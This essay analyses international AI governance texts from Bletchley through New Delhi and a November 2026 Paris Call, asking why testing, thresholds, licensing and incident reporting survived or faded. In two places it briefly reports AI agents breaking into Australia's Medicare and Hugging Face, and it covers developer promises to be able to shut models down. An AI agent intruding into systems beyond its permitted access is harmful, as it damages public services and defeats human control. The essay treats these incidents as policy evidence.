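A commons was originally a resource, such as a pasture or fishery, that a community shared. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for her work on commons, found that those that lasted usually had clear rules on how much each person could take, and members who watched for cheating. Software and training manuals do not run out when people copy them, so a digital commons can work with looser rules. It still needs contributors, and no one in New Delhi made a specific commitment to contribute.

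The closest model is probably the repository India set up when it chaired the G20 group of large economies in 2023, where governments could voluntarily share the software behind public services such as digital identity and payments. The slogan of that presidency was the Sanskrit phrase *Vasudhaiva Kutumbakam*, "the world is one family", which the AI declaration cites as the inspiration for sharing AI resources. No drafter is on record as linking the declaration to the repository, so the evidence for a connection is only their resemblance.

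Safety comes under "Secure and Trusted AI", where the governments recognised the importance of security, technical solutions, suitable policy frameworks and "industry-led voluntary measures". They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that "all can access and adapt to their contexts". A small country could use these benchmarks to check a system it wants to buy. But nobody has a duty to test anything, there are no thresholds, no experts are asked to assess the risks, and the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear.

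The New Delhi declaration also dropped much of what Paris had taken from climate policy. It does not mention climate change, the Sustainable Development Goals or the Paris Pact, and its passage on energy is about efficiency and lower costs. It also omits human rights, which the Paris text mentioned three times. These omissions and the voluntary wording probably explain why the United States could endorse the text. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft from nine days earlier, is nearly identical, so the compromise was already in place by then.

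Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its earlier complaint, since the New Delhi declaration has even less on national security and global governance than the Paris statement Britain had refused to sign. Perhaps the government decided that such texts were not worth a quarrel with the hosts. Signing was also easier once the United States had signed.

### Was safety abandoned?

Many people who work on AI risk were disappointed by the Paris summit. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called the draft statement a "wasted opportunity" to build on Bletchley and Seoul. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* found no substantial commitments on safety in the final text, even though the first full *International AI Safety Report* had just come out.

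The treatment of safety at the event supports this view. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, discussion of that report was relegated to a back room, and participating organisations hastily arranged sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

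Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Expert Comment*, thought that Paris had missed an opportunity for global governance but still called the declaration "a welcome shift" away from the earlier focus on safety. The Australian Department of Industry's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) instead described the declaration as building on Bletchley and Seoul.

The best argument for the new agenda is that most countries have no frontier developer to test or restrain. A health minister in Mozambique has more reason to worry that AI tools will not work in local languages or will be too expensive for the country. More governments in this position took part as the agenda changed. Three African countries backed the Bletchley Declaration, seven signed in Paris and twelve endorsed the New Delhi text.

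Work on safety also continued. The institutes went on testing models together, the EU finished its code of practice, and the UN set up its scientific panel, which the Paris signatories had supported. Some of these bodies could do things that a summit of 87 governments could not, such as design a test for hacking ability.

But the critics are right about what was lost. Nobody else took over the promise of shared thresholds, which only governments could keep because they had made it to each other. In exchange, poorer countries got only a text about their concerns, with no budget, no deadline and no body to check whether anyone had shared anything. They also have a stake in safety, because a hospital in Nairobi is as exposed to an AI-assisted cyber-attack as one in London and probably has fewer people to deal with it.

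### Paris again, and then Geneva

Nine governments and nine companies signed a new declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026, after talks hosted by President Emmanuel Macron that returned to the subject of safety. The French title, used by the Élysée, is *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories cited the Hiroshima process and the Seoul company commitments as groundwork, but did not mention the Paris statement of 2025 or the New Delhi declaration.

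| | Paris statement, February 2025 | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 58, plus the EU and the African Union Commission | 87, plus the EU and a UN agency | Nine, plus nine companies |
| US, UK and China | China only | All three | UK only |
| Help for poorer countries | Public-interest platform | Commons, charters and playbooks | Easier access to evaluation methods and results |
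| Energy and climate | Energy observatory | Energy efficiency | None |
| Testing | None | Shared benchmarks, for those who want them | Common framework for evaluating frontier models |
| Incident reporting | None | None | Alert systems and shared reporting, still to be designed |
| Shutting models down | None | None | Developers promise to have the means |

The developers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised to be able to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". That wording covers the kind of agent that broke into Australia's Medicare. The signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This commitment is stronger than anything from Bletchley, though few such standards exist so far.

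Other promises are less firm. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and governments will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. Google, Meta, India and the United States did not sign. Britain did. Because the text is largely about security and evaluation, Britain's signature lends some support to the reasons it gave for refusing to sign in 2025.

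The next full summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", as set out in the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

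The Swiss have put Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, in charge of preparations for the 2027 Geneva summit. They have not announced any plan for an AI version of CERN. They want to highlight international law and fundamental rights, according to the Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026). La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported in July that the minister responsible, Albert Rösti, also wants developing countries to take part and governance to work in practice. The hosts have published no draft declaration, and their announcements so far include no testing duty or threshold. The United Arab Emirates is due to host the following summit, in 2028, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

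## Why some ideas lasted and others did not

The UN now has a panel for the scientific assessment of AI, but the shared thresholds that ministers hoped to propose after Seoul never appeared. Scholars, officials and campaigners have offered five main explanations for such differences. Each can be stated as a claim and tested against the record.

| Explanation | Claim | What would count against it |
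|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | States kept ideas that left them free to decide for themselves | A state refuses a text that asks nothing of it |
| Size | Larger and more varied groups agreed weaker texts | A larger group agrees stronger wording than a smaller one |
| Hosts and elections | Hosts chose the subjects, and new governments changed them, above all in Washington in 2025 | An idea disappears before the change, or a host wants something and fails to get it |
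| Companies | Companies favoured measures they could run themselves, and those survived | An idea survives that companies do not run, or fails although they backed it |
| Poor fit | Ideas failed where AI was too unlike the older field | A good comparison fails, or a poor one survives |

There are too few texts for statistical analysis. It is more useful to compare pairs of cases that are alike in most respects, such as two statements from one summit.

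### Was the idea ever in the text?

An idea may be missing from a declaration because nobody proposed it, not because governments dropped it. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) describes a draft of the Bletchley Declaration dated 16 October 2023. The draft called for tools for safety testing, and an accompanying document proposed a yearly expert report. The article does not mention licensing, a pause or proof of safety.

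Officials hoped to settle the declaration's wording by 25 October. Participants raised the ideas of a pause and proof of safety at roundtables on 1 November, the day the declaration came out, which was almost certainly too late to change it. The draft warned of harm from AI's "most dangerous capabilities", which negotiators softened to "most significant capabilities" in the final text.

Licensing is therefore better described as "absent" than "dropped" at Bletchley, unless an earlier draft containing it turns up. Licensing did come up at the closing press conference, where a journalist asked Rishi Sunak whether voluntary arrangements were enough compared with a licensing regime. Sunak replied that governments had to "keep up now, before you start mandating things", according to *UK AI Safety Summit* (Hughes, 2023).

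The Council of Europe's convention is better documented, because in December 2023 the Council published a draft with the disputed passages in square brackets. One bracketed article would have required governments to protect whistleblowers, and the adopted treaty has no such article. Another, on preserving health and perhaps the environment, was reduced to a phrase in the preamble. The draft also required governments to set up mechanisms for a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI, whereas the final text requires them only to assess the need for one. The final text kept the provision on testing before first use, still qualified by "where appropriate" or similar words.

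Negotiators dropped or weakened those ideas. It is fair to say they also dropped shared thresholds, because ministers had agreed in Seoul to work on them and the signatories in Paris said nothing more about that work.

### The dispute over private companies

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) gives the fullest account of the convention's negotiation. It draws on documents and on seven interviews from July and August 2025, with two members of the negotiating committee's bureau, a government negotiator, a European Commission official, an AI expert, and one representative each of civil society and business. The interviewees were anonymous and recalling events from more than a year earlier, so the account is better evidence of what each side wanted than of who persuaded whom.

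The European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, although the United States was only an observer. Commission officials slowed the start until EU governments gave them a mandate in November 2022. They wanted to be sure the treaty would not conflict with the AI Act, which was still being negotiated in Brussels.

The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies by default. The EU wanted it to cover them unless a government opted out. The United States wanted it to cover only public authorities, and companies working for them, unless a government opted in. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and President Biden's executive order applied mostly to federal agencies, so American negotiators said they could not promise to bind private firms.

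Talks on the Council of Europe's AI treaty stalled in January 2024. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. The political science blog The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* attributes the EU's eventual compromise to the risk that the Americans would walk out.

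Hoxtell considers the compromise on private companies an opt-in, while The Loop considers it an opt-out. The adopted text, which Rotenberg reproduces, sets no default and requires each party to choose how to address the risks from private companies. One of the three options in the December draft was similar, so the outline of the compromise was available before the stalemate. The Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly, PACE, still called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole".

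The concession won the signatures of all five governments that had threatened to stay out, but by the summer of 2026 none had ratified and become a party.

According to Hoxtell, American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security so that governments such as China's could not join while exempting their security services. The EU insisted on an exemption because its member states keep control of national security under EU treaties and had just secured a similar exemption in the AI Act.

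Each side resisted what its own law did not already provide for, which complicates the sovereignty explanation. If governments simply guarded their most sensitive powers, the United States should have been the first to ask for a security exemption. Governments seem instead to have agreed most easily to what they were already doing at home. The Hiroshima code fits this pattern. Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared it with the rules and guidelines of the G7 members and found "a high degree of interoperability", meaning the national rules could work alongside the code with little conflict.

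### Refusing a text that asks for nothing

Several writers treat sovereignty as central. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) argues that companies and campaigners may take part in AI diplomacy, but states remain the "decisive decision-makers" at every stage, from setting the agenda to carrying out the commitments. Martha Bennett, an analyst at Forrester, told Hughes that governments would not have agreed to the Bletchley Declaration had it contained "any meaningful detail on how AI should be regulated". Some authors covered by *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, consider treaties infeasible for now and recommend voluntary codes and standards instead.

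The record mostly supports them. No government gave an international body power over its AI industry, and the parts of the convention that would have been most burdensome became optional or disappeared.

The United States refused the Paris statement in 2025 but endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, under the same president. The subject matter had changed, mainly through the loss of the passages on climate and human rights. Sovereignty cannot explain the different decisions, because neither text was binding. American officials had not become more open to global rules either. In New Delhi, the White House's Michael Kratsios said his country "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

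An idea therefore seems to survive among many governments only if it limits their sovereignty very little, but this doesn't predict which of those ideas they will keep.

### Does a bigger group write a weaker text?

Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the New Delhi summit, argued that the event was "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas" to produce a meaningful agreement. It preferred that smaller expert or regional meetings develop solutions, which governments could later adopt at larger ones. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) similarly suggested that a narrower format could make decisions more efficient.

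At the Seoul summit, the larger group wrote the stronger text on thresholds. The leaders' declaration came from ten countries and the EU, as listed in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, including all ten of the leaders' countries, agreed a statement with far more on thresholds. Leaders often keep to generalities and leave details to ministers, which suggests that the type of meeting mattered more than its size.

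The ministers' text also gives some support to the explanation based on group size. It was weaker on testing than the Bletchley statement, which came from the same ten countries as the leaders' declaration. The ministers' group went further than the smaller group on thresholds but not as far on testing.

The number of countries involved does not predict legal force either. Seven countries and the EU produced the voluntary Hiroshima code, while the Council of Europe, with 46 members and several observers, produced a treaty. But the wish for more members did weaken that treaty. Hoxtell found that the Commission and many EU governments, including Germany and France, put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text. They could accept a weaker text because the AI Act would bind their own companies anyway.

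The variety of signatories may matter more than their number. China joined the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts, which discuss safety in general terms. It did not join the more detailed texts, which are the testing statement, the ministers' statement in Seoul and the Paris Call of November 2026. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, reports that China refrained from signing the Seoul Declaration. But that declaration came from a leaders' session with only ten countries, so the ministers' statement the next day is the better test of China's willingness to sign.

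China may have declined the detailed texts because of what they contained, or the drafters may have added detail once they no longer needed China's agreement. Without a record of China's reasons, either is possible. Similarly, the Paris Call may have attracted only nine governments because its text was demanding, or the small number of governments may have made it easier to agree on such a text.

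### What Paris wanted, and what Washington changed

The Paris statement is the main evidence for the explanation that hosts and elections set the agenda. Writing for RUSI, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described the summit as "adapting to post-election political realities" and admitted that he had underestimated how fast priorities would change.

The order of events suggests that thresholds were left out more because of the French hosts than because of the new American administration. Transformer's leaked draft, dated ten days after Donald Trump took office, already had nothing on thresholds. The hosts' interests also predated the American election. A French government commission co-chaired by Anne Bouverot had reported in March 2024, before the Seoul summit. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), she called for three of its proposals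 to be launched in Paris: a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries, and a World AI Organisation to define binding standards.

France got something close to the fund in the Current AI partnership. The World AI Organisation appears in neither the leaked draft nor the final statement. As host, France could choose the summit's subject, but it either could not get governments to accept an organisation that would set binding standards for them or did not try.

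American pressure is harder to trace. According to RUSI, The Times reported that the United States had demanded a statement that did not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. The final text mentions both the environment and the UN, and Hersey (2025) reported that successive drafts had given the UN more prominence. The final text omits existential risk, but so did the draft of 30 January. American officials may have made their demands before that draft, or the French may have anticipated them, but the text would not show either.

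CEPA, a Washington think tank, sees the New Delhi declaration as the culmination of a gradual shift that began in Seoul, where governments added innovation and inclusivity to safety. Joe Biden was still president then, so the American election probably sped up a change already under way. The election mattered most for which countries would sign and for American support of the UN panel.

A change of government does not always change policy. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit under the Conservatives, and the Labour government elected in July 2024 kept the country's AI testing institute.

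### Two promises about thresholds

Critics of the summits often point to the influence of companies. The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, observed that the second day had consistently been for closed talks between governments and companies, with hardly any campaigners present. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) describe the New Delhi summit as suffering from corporate capture. They report the journalist Karen Hao's charge that Sam Altman supports only cosmetic regulation that favours voluntary standards.

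Companies and governments each made a promise about thresholds at the Seoul summit, which comes close to a natural experiment. Both promises used the same idea and the same analogy to nuclear regulation, but twelve companies published frameworks while governments published no shared thresholds. A poor fit between the analogy and AI cannot explain the difference, because a threshold is no easier to measure when a company sets it.

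This supports the view that measures survive when companies run them, but there is also a more innocent explanation. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the company promises drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Ministers had no such frameworks to draw on and had to agree with one another, whereas each company could act alone.

The convention's history shows less sign of corporate pressure. Companies such as Meta, Microsoft and IBM could attend the plenary meetings, but governments excluded all outsiders from the drafting group. Hoxtell found that companies said little, and that their attendance fell considerably after the draft of July 2023. American firms expected the treaty to create no new rules for them, and European firms would have to follow the AI Act in any case, so they may have had no reason to oppose it. They could also have lobbied their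 governments at home, which interviews about the meetings in Strasbourg would not necessarily reveal.

Some ideas did not fit the pattern. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, at least in public, but the declarations did not include it. Scientific assessment lasted even though companies do not run it. However, two company heads had helped propose it, and it required little of them.

### Good comparisons that failed

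The last explanation is that some ideas failed because AI was too unlike the older field. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expresses doubt that anyone could police international limits on AI without "a global surveillance system over all uses of AI", and points to the tension with national sovereignty. Nuclear inspectors have less need for such broad surveillance because they mostly track scarce materials.

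Incident reporting is the clearest evidence against this explanation. Aviation is quite a good model for it, at least for the first notice to a victim or regulator, and governments could have copied a short deadline without solving any hard technical problem. But the international texts contain only vague clauses on reporting. Scientific assessment lasted because the people who adapted it shortened the IPCC's timetable.

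Poor fit is a more convincing explanation for licensing, because there is no agreed safety standard, and Sunak's answer at Bletchley relied partly on this kind of argument. But governments never reached the technical obstacles to an inspectorate, because they had not agreed on any limit for inspectors to check.

None of the five explanations accounts well for the second half of 2026, when American legislators returned to approval before release and nine governments signed a text on shutting models down. There was still no agreed safety standard, and the American president was the same, but AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare. Ó hÉigeartaigh had suggested in a 2025 RUSI article that a major security incident might make governments take AI risks more seriously. Many of the older rules also followed accidents, so events should be added as a sixth explanation.

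### When an idea moves into national law

Legislators can adopt an idea even after summit declarations drop it. The Paris statement of February 2025 left out thresholds, but by the end of that year they were in the EU's code of practice and in California's law.

But the ministers' plan for shared limits did not become law, and the new rules apply in only some countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that half of the jurisdictions it studied had no binding AI rules of their own. France and Germany rely on EU law, but Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa had no binding law covering general-purpose AI. Six of those seven had agreed to the ministers' statement in Seoul. The EU and Brazil together accounted for more than half of the binding provisions.

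The study also shows why counting words like "must" can mislead. It found 94 requirements containing "must", most of them outside binding law. It treated a "should" as enforceable if the issuing body had enforcement powers. By that standard, a recommendation from a regulator that can impose fines may matter more than a firm promise in a communiqué.

Legal force is also an incomplete measure of whether an idea lasted. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a comparison of EU and international instruments, notes that a UNESCO recommendation strengthens a political commitment even though, unlike a convention, it does not bind states. The voluntary Bletchley texts led to institutes that have tested dozens of models, while the one binding treaty is not yet in force.

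Some ideas that lasted may not have come from the declarations. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so much of it would probably exist without the 2023 Bletchley summit. Among the ideas that did not last, the common limit is the clearest international loss, because no country can adopt it alone.

### What the texts cannot separate

The evidence best supports the sovereignty explanation, provided that explanation also accounts for what each government's law already provided. Hosts clearly influenced which subjects got attention. Size alone is a weak explanation, and poor fit explains what happened to licensing better than what happened to incident reporting.

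The part companies played is the hardest to judge, because a measure that companies run themselves also puts little burden on governments, so we would expect it to survive under either explanation. Separating the two would require a measure that companies wanted but governments found burdensome, or the reverse. Licensing in 2023 comes close, but companies disagreed about it and Altman later changed his mind.

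Paris has a similar problem, because the host and the American government changed within the same year. The Geneva summit in June 2027 could help, because it will have a new host and probably a large and varied group, while Trump will still be president. If governments there agree to a testing duty, neither the size of the group nor the American government can have been as decisive as many people think.

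Better records would do more than another summit to explain why some ideas lasted. The most useful would be successive drafts of the summit texts, starting with Bletchley and Paris, that show which delegation proposed each change. Notes of officials' meetings with companies in the months before each summit would show whether firms asked for the measures they got. China's comments on the ministers' draft in Seoul would show whether it objected to the details or to something else. The Council of Europe's drafting group kept its documents confidential, partly because of earlier leaks, but its members could still give fuller interviews. British government departments normally transfer their historical records to the National Archives within 20 years, so some of the Bletchley papers may not be public until about 2043.
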